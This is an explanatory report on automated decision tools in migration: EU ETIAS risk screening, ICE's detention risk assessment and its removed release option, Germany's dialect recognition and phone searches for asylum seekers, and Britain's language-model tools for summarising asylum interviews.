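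The definition is broad. A threat to one country's international relations could cover a foreign dissident whose visit would annoy a friendly government. Catherine Forget, the Ligue's lawyer, calls the notion of risk "very badly defined" in an interview quoted by Statewatch. Border law has long used similar phrases, and legislators cannot list every danger in advance. But an officer who applies a vague phrase to one traveller has to explain that decision, while a risk indicator based on the same phrase may apply to thousands of travellers.

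If the Ligue wins, the security indicators could lose their legal basis, but the ruling would not directly affect those for illegal immigration and epidemics. The question does not mention AI, although eucrim's *Case C-846/25*, an entry in a database of EU criminal law cases, lists AI screening without preset criteria among the issues. The Court might therefore rule on the definition without deciding how far its judgment on airline passengers applies to ETIAS. Statewatch thinks the case could delay the system further.

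### Postponed without a date

The EU had planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that officials had removed that date from the official website during the summer. In July, the Commission told Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place". By 12 August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) was calling the delay indefinite.

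ETIAS has been delayed because the EU first wants the Entry/Exit System to be stable. That system became fully operational on 10 April 2026, but software trouble and long queues followed, and border posts could suspend biometric checks at busy times. The formal grace period ended on 6 September, according to Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit*, although nine countries have since had more time. In mid-October, ETIAS still had no launch date and was unlikely to start before 2027, according to Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*. No date seems to have appeared since.

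The delay is sensible for reasons beyond the queues. The screening rules will depend on the Entry/Exit System's figures for overstaying, and if a crowded airport fails to record a visitor's departure, that visitor will look like an overstayer. Travellers who mostly use one badly run airport would appear riskier than others because of these errors, and a risk indicator could then lead to extra checks on people of their nationality.

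Once ETIAS starts, border guards are unlikely to turn people away for lacking an authorisation during a six-month transition period. A further six months of leniency will follow for people making their first trip since the launch. The first year's figures will therefore be weak evidence of how the system works when it is compulsory for everyone.

### The evidence a launch should produce

ETIAS has no operating record, so its error rate is not yet known. It could eventually produce better evidence than the British or Canadian systems have, because the EU will know which approved travellers matched a risk indicator and, if the Entry/Exit System works, which of them left on time.

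The Central Unit must report regularly on "false hits", a term that is likely to mislead. Under the regulation, a false hit is a match that turns out to concern the wrong data or person. Ana's match concerned the right data and the right person, so it would not count as false even if she went home on time. The Central Unit could therefore report almost no false hits for an indicator that was nearly always wrong about the people it flagged.

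A proper test would compare travellers who matched an indicator with those who did not. Suppose that 10,000 people match and national units refuse 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 travel, and 360 of them overstay. That is 4%, or twice the 2% assumed for all visa-free visitors. But nobody knows what the 1,000 would have done, so the true rate for everyone who matched could be anywhere from 3.6%, if all of them had gone home on time, to 13.6%, if all had overstayed. Officials could narrow this range by approving a random sample of the people they would otherwise refuse on immigration grounds.

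Several other figures would help outsiders judge the system:

- the share of applicants of each nationality who match an indicator, and how much longer they wait;
- the refusal rate for the same indicator in different countries, which would show how much depends on the official;
- the number of appeals, and how many succeed;
- how well each indicator predicts overstaying compared with a random selection of the same size.

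Frontex could publish old indicators once it has stopped using them, which would answer the objection that applicants might exploit them.

A data protection impact assessment for ETIAS is due before the screening begins. In a report on its preparations up to September 2025, Frontex warned of a growing risk that it would not have one, according to Statewatch. Frontex blamed the Commission for not issuing legal guidance due in 2024. The Commission did not reply when Statewatch asked whether it had since delivered the guidance.

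## The US detention risk assessment that stopped recommending release

Since about 2013, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States, has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to keep in detention while their immigration cases go ahead. At first the software could also recommend release, but according to a later lawsuit, ICE removed that option in mid-2017.

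Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. Its purpose is to make sure that people come to their hearings and to protect the public. ICE also had too little space to detain everyone. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (DHS OIG, 2015) that more than 1.8 million people were in deportation proceedings and ICE had funding for 34,000 beds. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the department hoped the risk assessment would curb detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee.

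### From 178 data fields to a recommendation

An officer normally completes the assessment within five days of detaining someone. It has up to 178 data fields. Many only identify the person or describe the arrest. Twenty cover danger to the public, including the person's most serious conviction, and 27 cover flight risk, including past immigration violations and community ties. Another 31 cover "special vulnerabilities", including illness, pregnancy and past torture.

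The software scores these factors and compares the results with set thresholds to rate the person's danger and flight risk. It then weighs the ratings against any vulnerabilities and makes a recommendation. Originally, it could recommend release without payment, release on bond (money the person loses by not turning up) or detention without bond. It could also leave the decision to a supervisor, which it did for people with both a minor conviction and weak community ties. Supervisors review every case and can override the software if they give written reasons.

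For many detainees the recommendation made no difference, because the law requires ICE to detain people with certain convictions. *Using Risk to Assess the Legal Violence of Mandatory Detention* describes Josue, a 19-year-old from Trinidad who lived with close relatives and had sold drugs. The tool rated him a medium risk on both counts, but ICE had to detain him whatever the tool recommended. Mandatory detention helps explain why ICE still detained 80% of the people it arrested in fiscal year 2013, a figure from the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015).

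### Fitting the tool to the officers

The DHS inspector general examined 228,095 assessments from July 2012 to December 2013. The tool made no recommendation in 18.4% of them, and officers overrode it in 21.9%, or about 27% of the cases where it did make a recommendation. The inspector general concluded that the tool was slow and did not help officers decide whom to release.

Frequent overrides may mean that the software's recommendations are poor or that officers reject good ones. ICE could have found out which by checking what happened afterwards, but it did not evaluate how many people recommended for release absconded, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE told the inspector general that the tool was never meant to predict judges' rulings.

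ICE changed the scoring and the decision rules in August 2013 and January 2014. The override rate then fell to 7.6%, which ICE presented as an improvement. But the inspector general noted that ICE's measures showed whether recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make". Software can reach a very low override rate by copying the officers it is supposed to advise.

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to publish the algorithm, which they obtained through information requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had changed the points for some offences and the thresholds for each risk level, so that traits it had once treated as low danger now counted as moderate danger. ICE had also told supervisors they could override the tool to follow local policies on detention and bond. It then rewrote the scoring to reduce the overrides those policies produced.

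Evans and Koulish conclude that political preferences drove the algorithm and that it led to unconstitutional detention on a huge scale. Their account of the scoring is strong evidence because it comes from ICE's own records, but the constitutional conclusion is their legal argument. ICE could fairly reply that any risk tool needs a threshold and that a government may choose a strict one. But an officer who sees "moderate" on the screen may think a person is more dangerous when only the threshold has changed.

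### How the options disappeared

The New York lawsuit described changes that went further than new scores.

| Period | Release without bond | Release on bond | Refer to supervisor | Detain without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From about 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| From mid-2017 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The dates are approximate because David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, inferred them from when the recommendations stopped appearing. The New York Civil Liberties Union writes on its case page, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, that the program now recommends detention for all immigrants. This is a slight exaggeration, since the tool could still pass a case to a supervisor without a recommendation. The plaintiffs' lawyers also said that the 2017 version rated long-standing residents as high risks, according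 to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. If so, the tool treated long residence, which would normally count as a tie to the community, as a reason for detention.

### The New York figures

Judge Alvin Hellerstein's 2020 ruling in the case, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, quotes Hausman's figures for people the tool had rated low risk for both danger and flight.

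| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rated low on both risks | 874 | 322 |
| Released without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The share of low-risk people who were released or offered bond fell from 47% to about 4%. Campaigners often say it fell to 3%, but that figure leaves out people who were offered bond. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the 4% figure in The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022).

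An increase in arrests of more dangerous people does not easily explain the drop, because both columns contain only people rated low risk. If the 2017 version was harsher, those it still rated low risk should have been even safer to release than before. Even in the earlier years, officers detained more than half of the low-risk group, which suggests that the ratings had never had much influence on their decisions.

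The figures don't show how much of the drop the software caused. The plaintiffs alleged that the New York office adopted a blanket policy of refusing release at about the time ICE changed the tool. Officers may have detained people because the tool recommended it (an example of automation bias) or because their managers wanted it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a University of Maryland report on the New York data, blames officers. ICE used the tool nationwide, so comparing New York with other offices before and after June 2017 would help separate the two causes.

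### Velesaca v. Decker

NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued in February 2020 on behalf of Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorean living in New York, and others in his position. The law lets ICE either detain such people or release them on conditions or on a bond of at least $1,500. The plaintiffs argued that an officer must assess each person individually to make this choice, and that ICE had stopped doing so without announcing or explaining the change. They relied on immigration law, the constitutional right to due process, the rule that agencies must follow their own regulations, and disability law.

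The government denied having a policy of blanket refusal and did not argue that such a policy would be legal. A senior official in the New York office declared that supervisors considered every case, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending criminal charges. He added that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. The government also cited the tool's increased referrals to supervisors as evidence of human judgment.

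Hellerstein found this unpersuasive, writing that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". A large share of arrestees with criminal records in 2019 could explain the drop only if that share had risen sharply around 2017, but the evidence showed that ICE was arresting more people with no record. The number of decisions the tool left to supervisors also didn't matter if they almost never released anyone. Across all the office's cases, releases and bonds together had fallen from about 29% to under 2%.

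An immigration judge refused Velesaca bond because of his two convictions for drink-driving, but the lawsuit was about whether ICE had assessed him at all before detaining him. Detainees waited weeks or months for a hearing, and the complaint said that judges then released about 40% of them on bond. That is some evidence that ICE was detaining people unnecessarily, although judges may have heard facts that the arresting officers did not know.

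On 31 March 2020 the court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. It barred the New York office from using stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. Hellerstein rejected the request for an order on disability because the plaintiffs had no data showing that ICE ignored disability. The government appealed, then withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

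The injunction did not mention the tool, and ICE kept using it. In a brief that December, NYCLU (2020) reported testimony from ICE's witness that the agency had not identified a policy or practice to change. ICE was still using the June 2017 version of the tool.

The parties settled in March 2022, so no trial established what ICE had done to the tool or why. ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered, to take vulnerabilities and ability to pay into account, and to train its officers. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that officers also had to write their reasons on a worksheet and that ICE had to share data every quarter. The agreement banned a blanket policy but did not require particular outcomes, and it covered only the New York office.

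### Why an accuracy test would have missed the fault

To test the tool's accuracy, researchers would follow people after release and check whether those with high scores absconded or committed crimes more often than those with low scores. Even if the tool had passed this test perfectly, it would still have recommended detention for people it had correctly rated as harmless, because the fault was in the step after the scoring, where ICE had decided which recommendations the software could make.

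ICE's preferred measure, how often officers overrode the software, would have been even more misleading, because an office that detains everyone never needs to override software that always recommends detention. A count of each type of recommendation would have exposed the problem, because release recommendations would have dropped to zero. ICE told the inspector general in 2015 that it already kept this count, but NYCLU had to sue to get the data that showed how rarely the New York office released anyone.

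This also limits what human review of the software's recommendations can achieve. The officers had full authority to release people, but in New York they hardly used it. Better training on the software's error rate would not have helped if the office did not want to release anyone.

### The tool since the settlement

By 2024 many ICE offices were skipping the assessment. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises an inspector general's report that found officers had not completed one for 33% of detainees in the 2023 fiscal year and 43% the year before. The office in charge of the process had closed in January 2017, and nobody had taken over. Denver completed about a quarter of its assessments and New York all of them.

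The New York office had a perfect record of completing the form in years when it released almost nobody, so completing the form clearly did not mean the office was considering release.

The national figures suggest that the tool was still recommending detention almost automatically. Officers completed about 338,000 assessments in those two years, based on the numbers of detainees and omissions that HSToday gives, and the tool reportedly recommended detention for 339,478 people. The second count is larger than the first, so they don't match exactly, but they leave little room for any other recommendation. The inspector general was mainly worried about the 11,754 people whom officers had released against the tool's advice, often without adequate reasons. That concern is reasonable for the 328 whom the tool rated a high danger to the public. For the others, an officer's disagreement with a tool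 that nearly always recommends detention is weak evidence of a mistake. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation that ICE adopt a formal policy for using the tool.

In August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was breaking the settlement. Newsday reports that from March 2022 to February 2025 the New York office released 0.8% of the people covered and set bond for 0.4%. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice had continued after the administration that began it left office. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that the office released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025.

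The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, one of whom told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear". According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law and Enforce New Yorkers’*, monitoring is extended by one day for each day that ICE fails to comply.

In July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat people who had entered the country illegally as ineligible for bond hearings, even if they had lived there for years. Where ICE applies this policy, a risk score can have little effect on whether someone is detained. Federal judges have disagreed about whether the law allows the policy. ICE does not seem to have announced that it has retired the tool or restored the release option.

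### The Hurricane Score

ICE has a newer risk score, the Hurricane Score, for people it has released under electronic monitoring, such as by GPS ankle bracelet. This machine-learning model rates how likely someone is to abscond on a scale of 1 to 5, and the rating can inform decisions about how closely to supervise them. Little else about the model is public, and no published study appears to give its error rate or compare its results for different nationalities.

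In principle, ICE could test this score better than the detention tool, because people under monitoring have a chance to abscond and detained people do not. However, DHS OIG found that ICE counted people as absconders only if they vanished while still in the monitoring programme, and that from 2011 it had been removing many people from the programme before their cases ended. ICE counted 4.86% of those who left in the 2012 contract year as absconders, compared with 10.79% two years earlier. But it had stopped requiring about 65% of the 2012 group to take part, and it did not know how many of them absconded later.

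A model trained on such records would count someone who disappeared a week after their ankle bracelet was removed as a success. It could also create a feedback loop, because people with high scores are supervised more closely, so ICE is more likely to notice when they miss an appointment. If only about 5% abscond, most people with a high score will probably be false positives, as with the lie detectors. They may have to wear an ankle bracelet they did not need, or be returned to detention after a minor rule violation.

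## Germany's dialect recognition and phone searches in asylum cases

Since 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which decides asylum claims, has used software to check where applicants without a passport come from. One tool estimates the dialect in a recording of the applicant's speech. Another copies data from the applicant's phone and produces a report on their likely origin. These tools assess a fact about the past, unlike the risk scores in Britain and the United States, which predicted how people would behave. An error could therefore be proved in principle, but applicants without papers would struggle to do so.

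### Why the office wanted the tools

The outcome of an asylum claim often depends on the applicant's country of origin. In 2025 BAMF granted protection in 78.9% of the Afghan cases it decided on their merits, 26.8% of the Iranian ones and 3.6% of the Algerian ones, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), a federal government reply to questions from the Left party. The party's preface says that 49.9% of applicants in 2024 had no recognised identity papers. More than half of the applicants without papers whose claims BAMF decided on the merits got protection, so lacking papers is weak evidence that a claim is unfounded.

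In 2017 officials worried that people from other Arab countries were claiming to be Syrian, according to *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017). DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017) reported that Germany had used linguistics to check claims of origin since the 1990s. Germany now wanted to automate the work. BAMF had a backlog of 430,000 applications at the time.

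The phone searches were also linked to deportation. Anis Amri, who attacked a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, was a rejected asylum seeker whom Germany had been unable to deport because of problems with his Tunisian paperwork. IBTimes' *New German law would allow authorities to examine asylum seekers' phones* reported that the planned law might cover 50 to 60% of the refugees who had arrived in 2016.

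Asylum seekers now have much less to gain by falsely claiming to be Syrian. BAMF protected nearly all Syrian applicants until it paused decisions on their claims in December 2024. In 2025 it granted protection in only 5.3% of the Syrian cases it decided on the merits.

### The dialect test

BAMF's dialect tool is called DIAS. By October 2017 it had produced 1,200 usable analyses, according to a Bundestag paper. The test normally takes place when a person applies for asylum, and has four steps:

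1. The applicant speaks into a telephone for about two minutes, describing a picture in their mother tongue.
2. Software from the company Nuance compares the recording with models of different dialects, which it has built from samples of speech.
3. The software produces a report giving a percentage for each dialect, or the result "other dialect" or "other language".
4. The report goes into the applicant's file, where the caseworker can use it to prepare questions for the asylum interview.

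The software at first covered five broad groups of Arabic dialects. In July 2022 BAMF added Pashto, an Afghan language, and Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, an August 2022 answer to parliament, gives the size of the training data and the share of test recordings the software recognised correctly.

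| Dialect or language | Training recordings | Recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% (all Arabic) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | about 85% (all Arabic) |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | about 85% (all Arabic) |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | about 85% (all Arabic) |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | about 85% (all Arabic) |
| Farsi | 1,759 | 73% (Dari and Farsi) |
| Dari | 614 | 73% (Dari and Farsi) |
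| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

BAMF ran 9,923 tests in 2020 and 15,052 in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a second answer from November 2023, lists 29,632 tests in 2022 and 22,947 in the first half of 2023. The new languages probably explain much of the increase, although that answer's list of languages did not include Pashto. By August 2022 the tool had cost about €4 million.

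People in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories all speak Levantine Arabic, so a result of "80% Levantine" does not mean an 80% chance that the person is Syrian. The test might catch a Moroccan who claims to be Syrian, but not a Lebanese person who makes the same claim.

### What a 15% error rate means for 1,000 speakers

The government doesn't accept that the tool has an error rate, because it regards the result as only a clue. It does publish the recognition rate on test recordings, which for Arabic was about 80% from 2017 to 2020, 85% after BAMF first retrained the models in 2021, and 87% in 2023. The software therefore got 13% of the Arabic test recordings wrong in 2023.

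If 1,000 Arabic speakers all tell the truth about where they come from, software with a 15% error rate assigns 150 of them to the wrong dialect. Now suppose that 1,000 people say they are Syrian, but 100 of them come from somewhere with a different dialect. Suppose also that the software is right about 85% of each group, and that whenever it is wrong about one of the 100, it classifies that person as a Levantine speaker.

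| | Report supports the claim | Report does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Claim is false | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Most of the people whose reports do not support them, 135 of 220 (61%), told the truth. This is still a much better result than the lie detectors would achieve at a border, mainly because the example assumes that as many as one person in ten is lying.

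The total of 22% is close to the real figures for 2021 and 2022, when in about 22% of cases the reports did not support what applicants had said. That doesn't prove that one applicant in ten was lying, because the figure would be the same if everyone told the truth and the software was wrong slightly more often than in BAMF's tests.

### Borders, families and missing dialects

Linguists object that dialects cross national borders. Many people in eastern Syria, for example, speak an Arabic closer to Iraqi than to that of Damascus, so a correct analysis of their speech could count against them. People also change how they speak when they move, marry or spend years in a refugee camp, and someone talking to a foreign official may avoid local words to be understood.

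The test of Persian is especially worrying. Many Afghans have lived in Iran for years and picked up Iranian speech, so the software could correctly identify their Farsi and the caseworker could still draw the wrong conclusion about their nationality. Dari also has the fewest training recordings, and the Persian models had the lowest recognition rate when BAMF introduced them. Whether BAMF considers an applicant Afghan or Iranian matters a great deal, because it grants protection to Afghans about three times as often as to Iranians.

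Mark Liberman, an American computational linguist, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he said he was no expert on Persian languages. He directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of BAMF's training data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*. Where people grew up affects how they speak, and a test can pick up some of this, so other critics go too far when they dismiss the whole idea of inferring nationality from an accent as pseudoscience. The difficulty is inferring a country from a broad dialect group.

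Another problem is the uneven training data, which includes almost six times as many Levantine recordings as Iraqi ones. The Left party asked for the error rate of each dialect, but the government gave one figure for all Arabic, and an average can hide a weak model. If BAMF tested the five Arabic groups equally and the software recognised four of them 90% of the time, it could recognise the fifth only 65% of the time and still average 85%. BAMF also trained the Arabic models on its own anonymised recordings of applicants, and the government did not explain how it knew which dialect those people spoke. If BAMF relied on its own earlier conclusions about their origin, the models could have learned its mistakes.

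The results by nationality suggest that accuracy varies. In the first half of 2022, reports did not support the stated origin of 3% of Moroccans and 4% of Algerians, but 29% of Syrians and 71% of Sudanese. The software has no model for Sudanese Arabic, so poor results are to be expected. For Yemenis, the share jumped from 9% in 2021 to 72% in early 2022. Yemenis are unlikely to have become so much less honest so quickly. The number of cases may be small, since the government left out only nationalities with fewer than ten, but an increase this large should have led BAMF to check the software.

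### The reply that it is one clue among several

The government replies to these objections that DIAS results are not proof and do not decide cases. Caseworkers also consider documents, register checks and the interview, and if the report conflicts with the applicant's account, they must raise this in the interview. If considerable doubts remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a separate language report based on a new recording. An honest applicant with no papers may also welcome a dialect report that supports their account.

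This is a reasonable way to use weak evidence if caseworkers know how weak it is. A caseworker who reads a report that doesn't support the applicant's claims before meeting them may find ordinary hesitations suspicious, as the chief inspector feared with the red ratings in Britain's visa system. Hiding the reports from caseworkers in a random sample of cases would show whether this happens, as it would with those ratings. BAMF doesn't count how often it orders the separate language reports. In August 2022 the government said it was preparing to involve a German university in evaluating the tool. When the Left party asked again in 2023, the government knew of no evaluation that had taken place.

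### From the phone to the report

The legal basis for the phone searches dates from July 2017. Applicants without a valid passport must hand over any device that could help to establish who they are. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German group that brings test cases, supported a complaint to the data protection commissioner. According to that complaint (GFF, 2021), the searches are permitted only to establish identity and nationality. BAMF may not use the phone to check the applicant's reasons for fleeing or their route.

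BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS* (2024), an internal instruction, describes the phone search procedure. The applicant unlocks the phone, and an employee plugs it into a special computer, which copies the data and automatically writes a report. The employee returns the phone, and the report goes into a protected digital store. To see it, a caseworker must apply to a BAMF staff lawyer, who decides whether to release it. BAMF cannot take a phone by force, but it can close or reject the application of someone who refuses to cooperate.

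The report covers:

- the five countries with which the phone exchanged the most calls and messages;
- the languages of the text messages;
- address-book data, without the contacts' identities;
- browser and location data;
- account names, such as the one used for Google apps.

The computer copies much more than the report contains. Where it can, it takes text messages, emails and pictures, but not video or audio. BAMF stores the raw data, apart from the pictures, with the report. Only a few administrators can access the raw data, for maintenance or to give it to a court. There is no minimum age, and in 2022 BAMF copied data from 609 devices belonging to minors. In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025), Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who arrived in 2019, says the room full of screens felt like a cybersecurity centre.

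### How often the phones helped

BAMF's computers produced 6,486 phone reports in 2022 and 9,625 in the first half of 2023. In that half-year, 73.2% of the searches that BAMF evaluated gave no usable result, according to Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), the law firm handling the complaint, which cites government answers to parliament. Over the years, only about 2 to 3% of searches have contradicted what the applicant said. At these rates, roughly a quarter of searches would presumably support the applicant.

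Phone searches fail partly for technical reasons. In its instruction, BAMF warns staff that the report may come out completely empty if they choose a generic setting instead of the one for the exact phone model. Many phones also contain too little data, perhaps because their owners bought them on the journey.

A contradiction can also appear when the applicant is telling the truth. A photo from a relative can carry the location where the relative took it, and software struggles with Arabic dialects written in Latin letters. Someone who wants to hide their origin can buy a second phone or delete the data beforehand. The searches are therefore most likely to flag careless liars and honest people whose phones have a complicated history. Even a 2% contradiction rate catches some false claims, and a supportive report helps applicants who have no other evidence. But BAMF has to copy about 40 people's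 private data for each contradiction it finds, and the government has no figure for how many contradictions were mistaken.

### The Afghan applicant's case

An Afghan woman who applied for asylum with her daughter in May 2019 was among those who had to unlock their phones. She had lived in Iran for about ten years. She had no passport, but gave BAMF a tazkira (an Afghan identity document without biometric data), a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. BAMF copied her phone the same day. An interpreter noticed nothing unusual about her speech. Two weeks later a BAMF lawyer released the phone report, and in August BAMF rejected her claim.

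Her case shows how poorly this kind of report suits some refugees. An Afghan who has lived in Iran for ten years may well have a phone full of Iranian contacts and messages in Farsi, which are genuine but aren't evidence of Iranian nationality.

With GFF's support she sued over the phone search, and a Berlin court ruled in her favour in 2021. BAMF appealed directly to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) and lost on 16 February 2023 (case 1 C 19.21). The law allowed BAMF to "evaluate" a device only if milder means could not achieve the purpose, and the case depended on what "evaluate" covered. In *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023), the court ruled that it covered every step from copying the data to storing the report, and that BAMF had to meet the legal conditions before it demanded the access code. The court rejected BAMF's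 argument that copying a phone was not yet evaluating it, so it could copy first and consider alternatives later.

BAMF had milder means available in this case. It could have assessed her documents, checked official registers and asked the interpreter about her speech. The judges added that, as far as they could see, BAMF had never used the phone data to resolve any doubt about her identity.

The ruling did not ban phone searches or declare the law unconstitutional, and it did not concern the rejection of her asylum claim. Verfassungsblog's *Like Handing My Whole Life Over* (2023) called it an important victory that left some controversial aspects open. BAMF responded by having a staff lawyer decide, before any copying, whether the search was necessary. It now counted expired passports, identity cards and driving licences as less intrusive alternatives to a search, and marriage certificates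 could count too. It did not count the asylum interview, because it wanted the phone data beforehand to prepare.

### Parliament changes the law

These rules were in force for only a few months. An amended law took effect on 27 February 2024. It separates copying a phone from evaluating the data, so parliament in effect adopted a distinction that the judges had rejected. BAMF may now copy a device if the applicant has no valid passport, passport substitute or other suitable proof of identity. It has to consider milder means before it evaluates the data, but not before it copies the device.

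In an instruction from the same month, BAMF tells staff to copy phones as early as possible, ideally at first registration. The staff lawyer no longer decides before the copying and is involved only when a caseworker asks for the report. BAMF also states in the instruction that a tazkira is not suitable proof of identity. If the Afghan woman applied today with the same papers, BAMF would probably copy her phone on the first day again, and the law now appears to allow this.

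GFF's *Transparent refugees* accuses parliament of circumventing the ruling. Parliament was entitled to change the law, because the judges had based their decision on the law's wording rather than on the constitution. But the judges had treated copying a phone as part of the intrusion, and copying gives the state the same private messages whether or not a caseworker later reads the report.

The new rule could still violate EU law. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about police access to a phone that a court or independent authority must approve such access beforehand if it seriously interferes with a person's rights. A lawyer employed by BAMF is not independent of the agency, but it is less certain that the same standard applies to asylum procedures.

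In 2025 the data protection commissioner proposed to reprimand BAMF over the 2021 complaint because less intrusive means had been available in that case. The commissioner did not accept that the law itself breaches data protection rules. Jentsch Rechtsanwälte welcomed the reprimand but also asked for a ban on the searches.

A parallel law allows immigration authorities to search the phones of people who have to leave Germany. GFF and one of the people affected challenged it in Stuttgart in December 2024. In January 2026, the Bavarian court VG Bayreuth upheld a search under that law in *Klage gegen behördlich angeordnete Herausgabe sowie Auslesung und Auswertung eines Mobiltelefons* (2026), because the person's identity had been unclear for decades and no less intrusive option remained. Such a search is much easier to defend than copying a new arrival's phone at registration.

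### The dialect tool in court

No court appears to have ruled on whether the dialect tool is lawful or accurate enough. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that information about such systems has become so hard to get that the people affected find them difficult to challenge.

German procedure adds another obstacle, because people can normally challenge a procedural step only together with the final decision. The Federal Administrative Court made an exception for the order to unlock the woman's phone because it interfered with her personality rights, a separate matter from her asylum claim. Someone who objected to the voice recording might argue the same, but two minutes of talking about a picture reveal far less than a phone does.

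The other route is to appeal against the rejection of the asylum claim. The judge can then question the applicant again and reach a fresh conclusion about where they come from. Whether or not the judge believes the applicant, the judgment can rest on the interview, without any examination of the software.

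## Britain's language-model tools for asylum caseworkers

Since July 2025, Home Office caseworkers deciding asylum claims have had Asylum Policy Search, which answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. Since April 2026, they have also had Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises applicants' interviews. Both tools use a large language model, software trained on text to generate new text. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

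Both tools change what the caseworker reads, but neither scores applicants or recommends a decision. An error in their text can still affect the outcome, though less visibly than a red visa rating would.

### What the two tools do

A caseworker must weigh the applicant's account alongside evidence about their home country. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could attract persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and really fears being persecuted. The caseworker then judges whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant returns. Many applicants have no witnesses or documents, so the first step often depends on whether the caseworker believes them.

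Applicants give most of their account in one long interview. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it into a short document, which helps someone who did not conduct the interview or has forgotten the details. In the pilot version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

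Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask it whether the police in a certain country protect gay men from violence. The tool searches the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to earlier information requests, then writes an answer with references.

The best-known danger of language models is that they make things up. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists several less obvious ones. Models can neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which facts matter, and miss what a speaker implies. They may also do worse with cultures that appear less often in English-language texts. All of these weaknesses matter for asylum interviews, which are long, often pass through an interpreter, and may include events the applicant can barely describe.

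### How a summary could make an honest applicant look dishonest

In this invented example, an applicant called Mariam says that police arrested her twice for her politics.

| What Mariam said in the interview | What the summary says |
|---|---|
| Answer 31: police held her for two days in March 2022. Answer 58: they arrested her again in June, held her for three weeks and beat her. | Police held her for three weeks in March 2022 and beat her. |
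| Answer 83: she kept quiet about the beating in her first, short interview because the interpreter came from her home town. | Nothing |

The caseworker also has the record of that first interview, in which Mariam mentioned two days in custody in March, and a hospital letter that dates her injuries to June. Both documents match what she said but don't match the summary. The caseworker concludes that she has changed the length of her detention, got the date of her injuries wrong and added the beating later. Once the caseworker stops believing her about her politics, the claim fails at the first step, however dangerous her country is.

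In this example, the software merged two arrests and left out an explanation, but it didn't invent anything. Anyone who compared answers 31 and 58 would spot the mistake in a minute, but a caseworker reading a summary without references wouldn't know which answers to compare.

Mariam can get the transcript and the recording, so her lawyer could expose the mistake on appeal. An appeal would take time and, by a newspaper estimate quoted in the legal opinion, cost about £4,000. The same kind of error could help a dishonest applicant if the summary left out a real contradiction.

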